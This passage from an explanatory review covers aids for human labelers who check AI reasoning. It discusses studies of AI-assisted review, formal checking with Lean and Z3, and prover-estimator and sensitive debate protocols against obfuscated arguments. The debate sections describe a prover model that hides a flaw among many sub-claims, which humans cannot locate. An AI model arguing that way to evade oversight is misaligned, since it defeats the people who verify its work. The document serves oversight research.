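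*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people answered more accurately with a model's help, using 191 questions on which the model had especially low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7% alone. People gained 17.4 points where the suggestions were right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from adopting right suggestions rather than catching wrong ones. Jain and colleagues describe a similar limit for CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

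Help can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed an AI's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, but confidence rose only after the explanation. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, explanations from a language model did raise accuracy, to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone. Explanations may have been more useful there because a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of the question. Each group had only 20 people, and even those who saw the explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

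In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court files gained more from correct AI advice than they lost from wrong advice. But steps that leave a labeler unsure are likely to be hard for the model too, so its advice on them will be wrong more often than usual. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people correcting AI-made labels had a weak tendency to leave errors in place. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

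Critiques would help labelers most by pointing out what a solution leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning about a moral question contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing premise, compared with 15.5% of the sound arguments. However, the models tested in the study were also much worse at finding omissions than other errors. Confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%, without changing how much people said they trusted the model.

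The layout of the reasoning also affects how well labelers find errors, but the evidence on which layout is best conflicts. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), people using plain step-by-step text found 95.5% of planted errors, more than with any other format, although it wasn't the format they liked most. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people were faster and more accurate with interactive displays than with plain text. A project would have to test its own interface, and labelers' preferences aren't a good test.

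### Checking steps formally

A proof checker can remove all doubt about whether the steps of a formal proof follow, so labelers don't have to judge them. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is also a language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted.

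Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original. Suppose a step claims that a − b is never negative, which is false when a is 3 and b is 5. If the translation declares a and b to be natural numbers, Lean accepts a proof, because its subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. The proof is valid, but it proves a different claim from the one in the step. Checking the translation is often quicker than checking a long proof, but the labeler has to be able to read Lean.

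If a model can't find a formal proof of a step, that also doesn't show the step is false, because the proof may be too hard for that model. Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of university-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in ordinary language as the best formal system solved in Lean. That gap may have narrowed since, as both kinds of model have improved quickly.

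ReasonDiag, the system that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) present in *When the Chain Breaks*, applies formal checking to informal reasoning without requiring a full formal proof:

1. A language model sorts the sentences of a solution by their role and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
2. For each remaining step, the model lists the earlier steps it depends on.
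3. A fact-checking program looks for evidence on the web for and against claims about the world.
4. A language model translates each step and its premises into logical formulas, and Z3, an automatic solver, checks whether the step follows.

In one of their examples, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The solution gives the launch year as 1992 and computes 2025 − 1992. The subtraction follows from the premise, so it can pass the logical check, but the premise should fail the fact check because Hubble launched in 1990. Keeping the two results separate lets a labeler distinguish a valid step from a true one, which a single "incorrect" would not.

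The language model can introduce errors at every stage before Z3 runs. Chen and colleagues cite 90% recall for the method that lists premises. If a step needs three premises and the model finds each one independently with that probability, it finds all three only 73% of the time. A sound step can then fail the check because a premise is missing. The system also marks a factual claim as an error when the sources conflict or don't exist. This makes sense for drawing a person's attention to the claim, but a project that used the marks directly as labels would again be counting doubt as "incorrect".

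### Flaws that nobody can find

A judge can sometimes be certain that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ten equal ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these sub-claims are true, but the first is false because 8,633 is 89 × 97, which a patient person could discover. If the number were the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, a quick test would still show that it isn't prime, but no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time.

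This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes. It is especially damaging to recursive debate, a proposal for supervising work that people can't check in full. One model splits a claim into sub-claims, a second model picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. To expose a flaw, the second model has to pick the false sub-claim in every round. If each round has ten sub-claims and one is false, a model that guesses would pick correctly in all of five rounds only once in 100,000 debates. The problem arose on its own in earlier experiments with debate.

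### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate changes the second model's job so that it never has to locate the flaw:

1. The prover states whether the original claim is true and splits it into sub-claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false sub-claims.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
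4. The two models repeat the process on that sub-claim. In the last round, a person judges what remains.

If the estimator's probability for the final claim is p, the prover's reward in the last round is

$$R = a\,(v - p)$$

where v is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 otherwise, and a is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". The estimator receives −R. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, which compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the sub-claims imply. An estimator that contradicts itself from one round to the next therefore loses points if the prover predicts the direction of the change.

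Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can label the main claim false and give each sub-claim a 0.9 probability of being true. Suppose the prover then picks one sub-claim and argues that its probability is too low, and a person judges whether the sub-claim is true. The prover gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is zero, so the prover doesn't benefit from hiding the flaw.

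An honest prover has the opposite difficulty. If all ten sub-claims are true and the estimator gives the same answer, the prover gains only 0.1, although the estimator is completely wrong about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

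$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument with a small ρ is robust. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority, then ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. In a proof whose steps must all be right, ρ is the number of steps, and the method has no advantage over searching them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical sub-claims and debate for less exact ones.

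The guarantee has two parts. First, with d levels of splitting, a prover that answers correctly and gives a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can limit the average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers. The second part holds even for unstable arguments, so instability can make a correct prover lose but doesn't let a wrong one win on average.

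The result assumes that the prover can answer every sub-claim in its own argument, and that training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover. Each round can have only a few sub-claims, because adding one multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by roughly eight. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability in the main theorem.

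*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes two of these limits. In its protocol, the first model also commits to an answer for each sub-claim. The second model either shows that the argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or picks a sub-claim at random using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. If the first model is wrong, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false answer. With 99 studies, ρ = 4 and three levels, the second model catches the flaw in about one of every 64 debates, while a full search would cover 970,299 sub-claims. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for both models. But a correct claim that 50 of the 99 studies support still loses, because one bad study would reverse it.

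Both papers prove theorems, report no experiments with people, and assume a human judge always answers yes or no. Debate can leave the labeler a smaller claim to judge, but the theory doesn't cover a labeler who is still unsure about that claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem. The closest human evidence here comes from Jain and colleagues, who tested a simple version of debate in which people saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. This didn't make people over-rely on the AI, but it didn't improve their accuracy either.

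### Which aids suit code and medicine?

Debate seems well suited to code, because a dispute can often come down to a fact someone can look up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one model defending a large change to a program while another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to a library function, then to its documentation, and finally to which version of the library the live system uses. A person can check that in a minute without understanding the whole change.

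Formal checking also works for code, but here too the formal statement may not capture what was intended. If a specification requires only that a month have between 28 and 31 days, a program can prove that a function meets it even if the function always returns 30. Test results are like a certified answer, so labelers should judge an agent's steps before they learn whether the tests passed, at least when the label is meant to record whether a step was reasonable.

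In medicine, hiding the outcome from labelers is the aid with the best evidence. Quotations from guidelines and the patient's record, without a model's verdict, are also worth trying because they leave the decision with the physician. The model vote in MedPRMBench, by contrast, could block a physician's correction. Formal checking can confirm a dose calculation but not whether a scan was worth doing. Debate suits medical claims that rest on many independent studies, but it doesn't help when it narrows to a sub-claim such as "this scan is essential", which the facts alone can't settle.
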